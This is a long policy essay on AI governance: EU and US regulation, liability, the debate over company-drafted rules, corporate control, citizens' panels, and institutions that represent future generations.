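The European Union's AI Act does this for the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the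 European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer's duties resemble Goodin's supervisory duties of checking a process and correcting it. The duty to reduce systemic risks is broad, so it still leaves the developer a good deal of judgement.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, The National Law Review reported that month. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That is a reasonable ground for delay, but job applicants must wait sixteen months longer for protection.

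California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on companies' own plans. Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from hiding them. The arrangement is somewhat like Feiring's contract. A company says what it will do and the state holds it to that, so the company can make compliance easier by promising less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The maximum European fine for the same company would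 be $1.5 billion.

The American federal government has taken a less predictable approach. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Companies have good reason to fear a penalty, but outsiders cannot see what conduct would avoid one. This approach is almost the reverse of Young's model, but it is hardly clearer about what responsibility requires.

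Preventive duties do not compensate people who have already suffered harm. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help such people claim compensation. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an online history of the proposal, explains that it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have created a "presumption of causality", which a company could rebut, so that victims would not always have to prove how a system had caused their loss. This would have eased the kind of difficulty the pensioners face in proving that a broken duty caused the robberies.

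The AI Liability Directive never became law. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, citing "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July, and the Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made it official in October. Some writers describe the directive as adopted, including Buddeberg in her introduction, although one of her footnotes correctly records its withdrawal.

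The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it now counts software as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program will be able to claim under it. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so if a biased program rejects a woman's job application, she will have to rely on discrimination law instead.

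## Does making AI experts and companies responsible also give them power?

California's SB 53 holds developers to their own safety plans. This burdens them, but it also lets them decide which tests to run and which warning signs should stop a release. Anyone responsible for ensuring that AI turns out well needs some power over it, and may end up with more than the task requires.

### Influence to match the responsibility

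Persson and Hedlund argue that anyone with a responsibility must have a corresponding degree of influence. They imagine an association whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for keeping the finances in order but forbids the board to decide anything about money. They call this immoral and irrational. The members may make those decisions themselves, but then they should also keep the responsibility.

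Under Persson and Hedlund's principle, people who give someone responsibility ought to give them influence too, but they often don't. A clerk whose manager tells her to supervise a benefits system she cannot switch off has responsibility without influence. Under the principle, she can demand the power to switch it off or refuse the responsibility.

Persson and Hedlund say the principle has double edges. Giving responsibility to people with little influence can empower them. Suppose a city makes a committee of benefit claimants responsible for checking whether its fraud-detection system treats people fairly. The city then owes the committee the test results, an adviser who can interpret them, and a way to have the system stopped. If the city instead spares the claimants this task because they have enough to worry about, it also has an excuse not to listen to them. Persson and Hedlund therefore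 hesitate to spare vulnerable people responsibility for AI, although they think it makes sense to spare poor countries the cost of cutting emissions.

Responsibility can also entrench those who are already powerful. Assigning it by ability, position or desert tends to give it to the companies that build AI. If these companies become responsible for AI safety, they gain a reason to take part when officials write the rules. Persson and Hedlund expect early advantages to grow, because wealth tends to create more wealth and technological advantages tend to create bigger ones.

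People can be entitled to influence a decision without being responsible for it. A patient has a say over her operation, although the surgeon is responsible for performing it. The claimants can likewise demand a say because the system affects them, without agreeing to review test results. The city's excuse for ignoring them would therefore be a bad one, though officials might still use it.

Under Persson and Hedlund's principle, the influence that a responsibility justifies is also limited to what the task needs. An association's treasurer must be able to refuse an improper payment, but she doesn't need the power to change the association's purpose. Similarly, a developer responsible for keeping its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon needs the authority to delay the release and cut off dangerous customers, but not to decide how much risk the public should accept or which political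 opinions the model should favour.

### Dahl's case against guardians

The classic argument for giving experts the wider power comes from Plato's *Republic*. It holds that governing well requires knowledge and virtue, and that the few people who have enough of both should rule. Robert Dahl, whose definition of democracy Hedlund and Persson use, called this guardianship and considered it democracy's most formidable rival. He took its appeal seriously in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Everyone accepts that children should not govern, and so already agrees that competence matters. People also trust pilots and surgeons with their lives. The argument seems to suit AI well, since few voters could interpret a safety test and some mistakes may be irreversible.

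Dahl replied that technical knowledge is not enough to govern. Rulers also have to judge which ends are worth pursuing, and he denied that anyone knows this the way an engineer knows bridges. Even if every expert agreed that a new model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a 30% chance of leading to a cure for a common cancer, someone would still have to judge whether the possible cure justified the risk. Expertise is also narrow, so someone who excels at training models may know no more about unemployment or war than a bus driver does.

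He also distinguished delegating decisions from giving up control over them. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can still get a second opinion or change doctors, but people ruled by guardians cannot dismiss them and must hope that years in power do not lead the guardians to serve themselves.

In his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl argued that democracies were already close to guardianship in nuclear strategy. A small number of officials and advisers made decisions on which everyone's survival depended, and their expertise in weapons gave them no special authority on the moral questions. Those officials at least worked for elected leaders, while the executives of an AI company work for a board of directors.

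Voters may still choose badly because they are misinformed or care too little about people in other countries. Dahl argues that experts have no better claim to choose for everybody else. His argument still allows citizens to delegate a great deal to experts, provided citizens can find out what the experts are doing and take the power back.

Checking an AI company's work is a serious problem, because many of the people able to do it are the company's employees. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that there must be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies", as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A public testing institute can provide this independent expertise, which serves democracy as well as safety.

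### How the EU left values to the designers

The European Union's early work on AI shows how technical experts can end up deciding questions of value without anyone proposing it. In her 2022 study *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, Maria Hedlund analysed the main public documents from the EU process. The process began in 2016, when the European Parliament called for action on autonomous machines, and had reached the Commission's proposal for a regulation by April 2021. Hedlund looked for passages that assigned obligations, focusing on ethics by design, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and competition.

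Ethics by design, which the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI promoted, means building ethical norms into an AI system's algorithms and structure. Hedlund found that the question of who chooses those norms was still open after the responsibility had passed to designers and other technical experts.

Suppose a designer has to write a program that sends out ambulances. Of every thousand calls, 900 come from the city and 100 from villages:

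| | City wait | Village wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep most ambulances in the city | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| Station more near the villages | 8 minutes | 15 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

A designer who minimises the average wait will choose the first plan, and the villagers will wait twice as long as they would under the second. Medical evidence can help compare the harm from each delay, but no technical fact settles how to weigh the villagers' interests against those of people in the city. If the regional council gives no instructions, the designer will decide, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

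Hedlund accepts that engineers always make choices that affect users, so ethics by design might at least make these choices explicit. But it matters who the engineers are. She cites a 2021 global survey in which nearly 92% of software developers were men, and notes that a few large companies dominate the market. Even a well-designed system can serve an unethical business. Designers gain influence from the arrangement, but they also have to keep records of their data and methods, and there were few good tools for this at the time.

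AGI gradually disappeared from the discussion. In 2017 the Commission said it wanted to address concrete problems rather than "speculative" ones. In its 2018 draft guidelines, the expert group nevertheless raised the possibility of self-improving AI and warned that it might conflict with keeping humans responsible. The group toned this down in the final version, in April 2019, and added that many people considered such concerns unrealistic. By 2021 the Commission was proposing rules for situations that could "reasonably be anticipated in the near future", although it also described its definition of AI as "future-proof".

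Hedlund suggests that politicians favour problems they can deal with during their terms of office, and that industry representatives probably prefer to discuss the products they are working on. These explanations are plausible guesses, since motives cannot be established from documents. The subsequent AI Act of 2024 brought back some of the missing subject by setting duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

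Competition, by contrast, was a constant theme. The documents repeatedly state that ethics must not hold back innovation, and they came to present ethics as a way for Europe to gain a competitive edge. The expert group called this "responsible competitiveness". Hedlund compares it with the EU's arguments over biological patents in the 1980s and 1990s, when lawmakers added ethics to reassure a hostile public. She concludes that the documents discussed how AI could give Europe an advantage, but never what kind of society people wanted or whether AI would help create it. This may be a little harsh, because a safety rule that a government adopts to attract customers still protects people, at least until it starts to reduce sales.

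The expert group had 52 members from industry, universities and civil society, with industry dominant. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that it had only four ethicists. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the final guidelines softened them into "critical concerns".

This is one disappointed member's account, and Hedlund left to later research the question of how the dominance of such participants had affected the outcome. The Commission's 2021 proposal still banned one of the practices on Metzinger's list of red lines, the scoring of citizens by the state. The experts could influence the agenda, but elected politicians had to pass the law.

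### Companies that ask for rules

Some AI companies take on responsibility before a government assigns it to them. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead several times for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

He does not ask the public to rely on this. In November 2026 he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since a single company's defection could put everybody at risk. According to Stanton, he wants legislation with five elements:

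1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has already agreed to do.
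4. A much more capable model could not help to develop its successors until a waiting period had passed.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Other companies made similar requests the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

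David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Economists use this term for regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Sacks argues that safety rules impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot.

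If assessments, evaluators and lawyers cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. Sacks adds that the burden is lighter for a company with a single family of models. If checking a model costs $100,000, a firm that adapts 200 small models for business customers would also pay $20 million.

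Lawmakers can meet much of this objection by exempting small companies. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which $20 million would be at most 4% of revenue. But exemptions based on computing power may not last. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's prediction that an earlier Anthropic proposal, covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $50 million now would cost about $1.6 million in ten years, which many start-ups could afford.

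However, a model that can help somebody attack a power station is just as dangerous if a company of twenty people built it. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially those that people can download and alter. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would match the danger better than one based on revenue or computing power, though capabilities are harder to measure.

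According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rather rely on product liability than have officials approve models. This is attractive because no agency, and no company with friends in the agency, could decide who may build AI. Independent courts would judge each case on evidence of actual harm. The other half of Sacks's position is in the title of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But this also gives companies power, because each developer would decide how much risk to impose on everyone else before any harm occurs. Dahl thought expertise gave nobody the right to make that decision. Courts also cannot undo a catastrophe, or collect damages from a company that the catastrophe has bankrupted.

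A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. It is more useful to ask what the company would give up. Amodei's November plan includes real concessions, since the government could stop Anthropic's own models and outsiders would watch its staff at work. The limits on speed are more ambiguous, because a waiting period might help rivals catch up, but a limit on the whole industry's pace might keep the leading companies ahead.

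There is also little sign that Anthropic controls its regulators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside the company. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Congress had passed none of what he asked for.

### The draft bill of October 2026

Some safety advocates complained, contrary to Sacks, that Anthropic had asked for too little. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had given to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack,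 or a model that escaped its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws on AI.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. He thought the draft might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they were at the time. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said some ideas, such as those on pacing, were so new that the company had not yet worked out how to write them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agreed that a bill need not contain everything its sponsor would like, but found even this compromise unacceptable. Anthropic then promised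 to revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

There is a good argument for strict limits on the government's power, because a government that could block any model it considered harmful might block one for criticising the president. In June, the Commerce Department used this kind of discretion to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In his November essay, Amodei still wanted a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", though he accepted a broader test of unacceptable risk.

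But the draft also shows how much power comes with writing a definition. A model expected to kill 40 people and cause $900 million of damage would fall below both limits. A model that spread so much false information that voters no longer knew whom to believe would also fall outside the definition, because that is not one of the three listed dangers. The draft would also let companies pay the organisations that evaluate them. The payment could not depend on the result, but an evaluator that hoped for more work would still have a reason to please its client.

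A company can explain what its models do and which rules would be impractical, but it doesn't have to draft the law that governs it. Noah (2026) takes a similar view in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejecting both Trump's opposition to regulation and any plan to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. To draft the law themselves, legislators need their own advisers who know enough to tell the company when it is wrong.

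### Who controls the company?

In practice, whoever controls a company holds the power that comes with its responsibility. Anthropic described how it is controlled when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Fortune reported that public shareholders would have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own.

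The case for this structure is that ordinary shareholders might punish caution. If a company delays a training run and loses sales, investors could replace its managers with people who would not delay the next one. Trustees without stock have less reason to put the share price first. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should weaken their financial motive, and they can do so without losing their vote.

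Dahl's objection still applies. The founders may be wise and well-intentioned, but the public did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust partly checks them, and its power has no end date, but its terms can change. These arrangements may keep investors from compromising safety, but they give everybody else no say. Companies controlled by ordinary shareholders do not give the public a say either, so the remedy has to come from outside the company.

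### Citizens' panels and public input

Elections are the public's main way to control experts, but voters choose between parties on many issues at once, and few have time to study AI. Dahl suggested supplementing elected legislatures with a "minipopulus", a group of perhaps a thousand citizens chosen at random. They would study one issue for about a year with the help of specialists, then announce their conclusions.

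Random selection prevents a company or party from filling the panel with its supporters, but a small panel can leave out minorities by chance. A minority that makes up a tenth of the population would have no member on a purely random panel of 11 people about 31% of the time, compared with about 0.2% of the time on a panel of 60. Organisers of small panels therefore usually adjust the draw to match the population in age, sex and other characteristics.

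The British campaign group Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI in November 2023. The panel's 11 members were selected by lottery to be broadly representative of England. They spent several days following the public events around the British government's AI Safety Summit and questioning experts. They recommended, among other things, a global body to govern AI and a British system of governance with citizens at its centre. The government had no obligation to adopt the recommendations or reply to them.

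Companies have also asked the public to help write the rules for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, consulted about 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. The participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a written set of principles, and trained an experimental model on it. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's, and about equally capable.

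Anthropic was free to ignore the result. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of the models it sold. The public's constitution also left out statements that divided the participants, so the exercise did not settle the hardest questions, which most need a legitimate way to be settled.

In August 2025, OpenAI ran a larger exercise in which more than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the spec, and the company changed some passages where they did not. It rejected other changes, including one that would have let its models write political content tailored to particular people, which it feared could enable mass political targeting.

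OpenAI may well have been right to refuse, since refusing probably protects democratic debate better than doing what the participants preferred. But it acted as a guardian, because it asked the public a question and then decided for itself whether to accept the answer. People who disagreed could not vote the decision down, although they could use another company's model.

A government can bind itself more firmly. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked an assembly of 160 citizens and a chair to consider how it should elect its parliament. A lottery chose most of the members, one man and one woman from each electoral district. The government had promised beforehand to put any change the assembly recommended to a referendum, so neither it nor the parties could quietly drop the proposal. In 2005 nearly 58% of voters supported the proposal, but it failed because it needed 60%.

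Congress could use a similar procedure for the thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill. Whether the government should be able to block a model that might kill 50 people, or 5, or one that threatens an election, depends mainly on what risks people are willing to accept. A panel could hear from the companies, their critics and independent testers, and Congress could commit in advance to vote on the panel's answer. Developers would still advise on how to measure the risk and be responsible for keeping their models below the limit. But they sell their models worldwide, so an American panel would also be setting limits for people in Kenya and India, who could not serve on it.

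## How can democratic governments act for people who cannot yet vote?

People born in 2100 may have to live with the results of an American law on AI, but unlike Kenyans who object to it today, they cannot protest or have their government complain on their behalf. *Representing future generations* (2010), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, examines presentism, the tendency of democracies to favour people living now over people who will live later. Democracies have usually helped people without a voice by giving them the vote, as they did for women, but they cannot do this for people who do not exist yet.

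### Why democracies favour the present

Short electoral terms are the most familiar reason governments favour short-term results. MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, imagines a government that can afford either an economic stimulus or better schools, but not both. The two plans cost the same, are equally likely to work, and have equal support from voters. The stimulus will show results within a four-year term, while the schools will take 15 to 30 years, by which time another party may take the credit. The government therefore has a reason to choose the stimulus even though its voters are not short-sighted.

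Voters also have reason to doubt that later governments will keep a long-term promise. Suppose a measure costs each voter $10 now and will return $30 in twenty years, but only if every government until then continues it. If there are five elections in that time, each with a 20% chance of producing a government that cancels the measure, it has about a 33% chance of surviving. Its expected return is then about $9.80, which is less than it costs, so even a voter who values future money as much as present money should reject it. Experiments suggest that such doubts explain much of the public's preference for quick results, and that impatience explains little of it.

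Such doubts can be justified. Santos Campos (2024) notes in *The Semi-Future Democracy* that the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement on climate change under one president and rejoined it under the next.

Interest groups add to the problem because they nearly always represent people alive now. A company that would lose sales next year under a new testing rule can hire lobbyists to oppose it, without facing any lobbying from the people the rule would protect in 2060. Thompson adds that older voters, who are numerous, tend to win policies that younger people pay for, such as pensions financed from current taxes.

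Thompson sees some good in presentism. Because democracies answer to living people, they are less likely than other governments to sacrifice a whole generation to a vision of the future. Presentism also gives people today some protection against anyone who asks them to accept grave risks from AI for the sake of enormous benefits centuries away.

On the available figures, democracies seem to plan further ahead than autocracies, although some writers on climate change have concluded that authoritarian governments would do better. Jamie McQuilkin's Intergenerational Solidarity Index uses national statistics on carbon emissions, child mortality, saving and other matters to estimate how well each country provides for later generations. Santos Campos quotes Roman Krznaric's 2020 comparison of this index with a measure of how democratic each country is. The average score was 60 for democracies and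 42 for autocracies. Krznaric classed 75% of the 60 democracies as long-term, compared with 37% of the 62 autocracies, and 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries were democracies.

This does not prove that democracy makes countries more farsighted, because democracies are also richer on average, which may explain part of the gap. The index also leaves out AI, so a country could score well while building a surveillance system that future generations could never dismantle. Santos Campos warns that the data are out of date, and that China might do much better if it keeps its recent climate promises. He does not want the case for democracy to depend on such comparisons, because he thinks a democracy's legitimacy comes from how it makes decisions. If legitimacy came from results, a democracy would become illegitimate whenever it failed to produce the best results.

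MacKenzie argues that democracies are not inherently short-sighted. In his view, people who think they are treat elections as the whole of democracy and voters' preferences as fixed, although public debate can change what voters want.

### Trustees of the democratic process

People today cannot know whether citizens in 2150 will want national parks or even need renewable fuels. Thompson argues that whatever those citizens want, they will need a way to decide on it together, so present citizens should look after the democratic process as its trustees. He calls this democratic trusteeship. Other writers infer from the same uncertainty that governments should give little weight to such distant people.

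The duty to leave successors able to make collective decisions comes in two versions. The modest version requires people to leave their successors at least as much capacity for these decisions as they have. The demanding version requires them to leave as much as they can without reducing their own. Suppose a parliament has only two staff members who can check the AI systems that ministries use. Under the modest version, it must leave its successors at least that much expertise. Under the demanding version, it should train more people, since this would give its successors more control without reducing its own.

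Trusteeship is close to Hedlund and Persson's aim of leaving later people able to choose their own values, but Thompson says more about which limits on later majorities are acceptable. He allows only limits that a majority needs to reach settled and informed judgements. Protection for a free press would presumably qualify. Otherwise he would leave later citizens free to adopt a different voting system or hold more referendums.

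Trustees' duty avoids the non-identity problem because they protect a process rather than particular people. But it covers less than many people want from a responsible government. Trustees have to try to prevent extinction because it would end the democratic process. However, they could fulfil their duty and still leave behind a world where people can vote freely but have bad lives. Thompson thinks theories of justice also offer guidance on what people owe to later generations, but that these theories need a supplement because people will continue to disagree about what justice requires.

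### Representatives whom nobody can dismiss

Voters can remove a representative who ignores them, but anyone who represents people born in 2100 in 2026 will have left office long before those people can complain. Nor can they authorise anyone to speak for them. Santos Campos tests the idea of representing future people by looking backwards. People alive today were once the future people of the past, so they can ask whether a dictator who spoke about his nation's future a century ago was representing them. His students often disagree about such questions, even when they all accept that they have duties to future people.

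Some theorists have proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of the future. Under one scheme, members of environmental groups would elect them, giving those members two votes and everyone else one. Under another, all citizens would have a second vote, but the government would decide which candidates were genuinely devoted to future generations. Thompson objects that such schemes sacrifice either equal votes or free association to make the representatives look accountable. The representatives would still answer only to people living now.

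He thinks it would be better to admit that these representatives cannot have constituents in the normal sense. His model is the tribunes of ancient Rome, who stood apart from ordinary politics and could veto laws to protect the common people. A modern trustee could be a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens. Later generations could not dismiss either, but would probably have more in common with the citizens.

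*Who should represent future generations in climate planning?* (2022) proposes choosing representatives for future generations by criteria that those generations could hypothetically accept. These criteria might exclude someone with an obvious conflict of interest, such as an AI company's lobbyist. However, hypothetical acceptance is not consent, and somebody alive today has to judge what future people would accept.

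The objection is therefore sound, but how much it matters depends on how much power the trustees have. If they could overrule parliament, they would be guardians of the kind Dahl opposed. A power to delay a decision or demand reasons for it is much easier to justify. Thompson suggests that trustees could, subject to court review, suspend measures that seriously threaten later citizens' democratic capacities. He also proposes that governments publish "posterity impact statements" about such measures.

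Suppose a ministry wants to sign a twenty-year contract for an AI system that decides who receives benefits, and the supplier will keep all the records. In its statement, the ministry would have to show that the contract was necessary to carry out what voters wanted. It would also have to show that no reasonably priced alternative, such as a five-year contract with copies of the records, would leave later governments freer.

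### What happened when governments tried

Several countries have created bodies to speak for later generations. Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, argues for such offices but doubts that one design would suit every country, because political traditions differ. The existing bodies vary a great deal:

| Body | What it could do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations, from 2001 | Advise parliament on bills and delay them | Ended after one term |
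| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, created in 2007 | Investigate complaints and oppose damage to the environment | Became a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012, with weaker powers |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, from 1993 | Reply to the government's report on the future and study new technology | Still operating |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, from 2016 | Advise public bodies, investigate them and make recommendations | Still operating |

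The Israeli commissioner's power to delay bills may have led politicians to let his post lapse. Two researchers, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor McKillop, gave the Welsh parliament this example of the danger of making a commissioner too powerful. It is only one case, and the politicians may have had other reasons, but a government has a motive to abolish a commissioner who holds up its bills.

Finland's committee is in less danger because its members sit in parliament. Voters can dismiss them, which also answers much of the objection about accountability. But they face the same electoral pressures as their colleagues, and the committee rarely handles bills, so a government can praise its work without changing its policies. The Welsh commissioner has asked the Welsh parliament to set up a similar committee, according to Future Generations Wales' *Future generations don't have a vote*.

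Wales offers the most detailed evidence. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to work towards seven goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales, and to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The Act covers 55 public bodies, according to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). The Future Generations Commissioner mostly advises and encourages them. His strongest power is to hold a formal review, in which a public body must give evidence and respond to his recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them.

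*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, examined the Act's results after ten years and concluded that progress had been slow and mixed. The Auditor General for Wales had found that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing everyday decisions, but was not driving the system-wide change intended. The commissioner, Derek Walker, told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals. Several organisations pointed out that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision, and one described failed attempts to use it against fast food outlets.

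Money is part of the explanation. The commissioner's office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. By March 2026 commissioners had used their formal review power only twice, though Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) lists another review. Reviews are expensive, and the commissioner has depended on ministers to pay for them, even when the government itself is under review. The committee recommended considering a change in the law so that the Senedd would appoint and fund the commissioner. It also wanted the government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court.

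The Welsh government rates the commissioner's work more highly. In the Senedd's *WQ98173* (2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question, it credited the commissioner with helping to bring about a 2023 duty on socially responsible public purchasing. This may well be right, but a government has a motive to judge its own policy favourably. Several witnesses told the committee that it is hard to prove that the Act caused any particular decision. Brexit, the pandemic and the rising cost of living all affected public bodies in the same years, and nobody can observe what would have happened in Wales without the Act.

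The idea of acting for future generations has spread further than the evidence that it works. On 22 September 2024 the 193 members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding. Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* (2026) reports that the UN has also created a special envoy for future generations, inspired by Wales. The UN's members adopted a Global Digital Compact, which covers AI, on the same day as the declaration. But Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, found that nobody had yet tried to connect the two documents. They propose a Global AI Foresight Network to do so.

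### Can deliberation lengthen people's horizons?

These bodies would be harder to ignore or abolish if they had strong public support. In *Deepening Democracy for the Long Term* (2023), the political scientist Graham Smith argues for involving the public much more. Many people blame voters for short-term politics, but Smith replies that how far ahead people look depends on the setting. People rarely think about the next century while deciding what to buy for dinner, but they can at a meeting designed for that purpose.

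Drawing on MacKenzie's work, Smith suggests that discussion might help by slowing people down, so they rely less on their first reactions. They also have to give reasons that others can accept, and it is hard to argue openly that one's own convenience matters more than other people's grandchildren. Discussion can also help people agree on goals and test whether others are committed to them. Smith adds that people from different backgrounds notice different dangers, so a varied group should have a better idea of what later generations might need.

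Not every kind of participation has this effect. In Brazil, many cities have let residents help decide how to spend part of the budget. Smith notes that these budgets have often paid for lasting improvements to poor neighbourhoods, such as roads and sanitation, but that annual rounds of spending are less suited to projects that need many years of steady funding.

Smith gives good reasons to expect that deliberation makes people think further ahead, but does not measure the effect. Thompson offers some encouragement from the citizens' assembly that considered British Columbia's voting system. He writes that, by all accounts, its members looked past local concerns and concentrated on the long-term good of the province. However, changing a voting system requires very little sacrifice from the average citizen. Asking an assembly to accept higher taxes or a slower search for new medicines in order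 to protect people in 2100 would be a harder test. Other voters would also have to be persuaded without having been through the same discussion.

### When the future arrives within one term

Most of these institutions grew out of concern for the environment, where a decision's worst effects may come decades later. Many of AI's effects could come within a single electoral term, and most of the people affected are already alive. Thompson distinguishes presentism from a society's neglect of its own long-term interests, which he considers more a failure of prudence than of morality. Caney's *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* treats both as harms of short-term politics. A woman of 30 who may lose her job to AI in 2029 needs a government that prepares for that rather than a commissioner for future generations, and she can vote against a government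 that fails to prepare.

This gives politicians a stronger motive to act than they have over the climate of 2100, but some causes of short-sightedness remain. AI companies can still lobby against rules that would reduce their sales. Prevention is also hard to see, however soon it works. If a testing rule stops a disaster in 2028, voters in 2029 will notice what the rule cost and may doubt there was ever any danger. MacKenzie's government would still prefer the stimulus, because it could point to the jobs created.

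Some people affected by governments' decisions about AI are alive now but cannot vote on them. A child who was ten in 2026 cannot vote in most democracies until 2034, and by then governments may have decided how schools and courts will use AI. A representative of future generations could reasonably speak for the child as well, but people affected in other countries need international agreements.

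Existing institutions for future generations also work slowly. Welsh ministers must publish a report on future trends within 12 months of each election, according to Future Generations Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). Now that the Senedd has four-year terms, a report published in spring 2027 might not be followed by another until spring 2031. Four years is a reasonable interval for reporting on population changes but far too long for reporting on AI.

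The Welsh commissioner has begun to address AI before the next report. His strategy for 2023 to 2030 included it, according to Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024). In November 2026 he called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until there were national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). CPRW, a countryside charity, then backed a pause pending a full assessment of the centres' combined environmental effect (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

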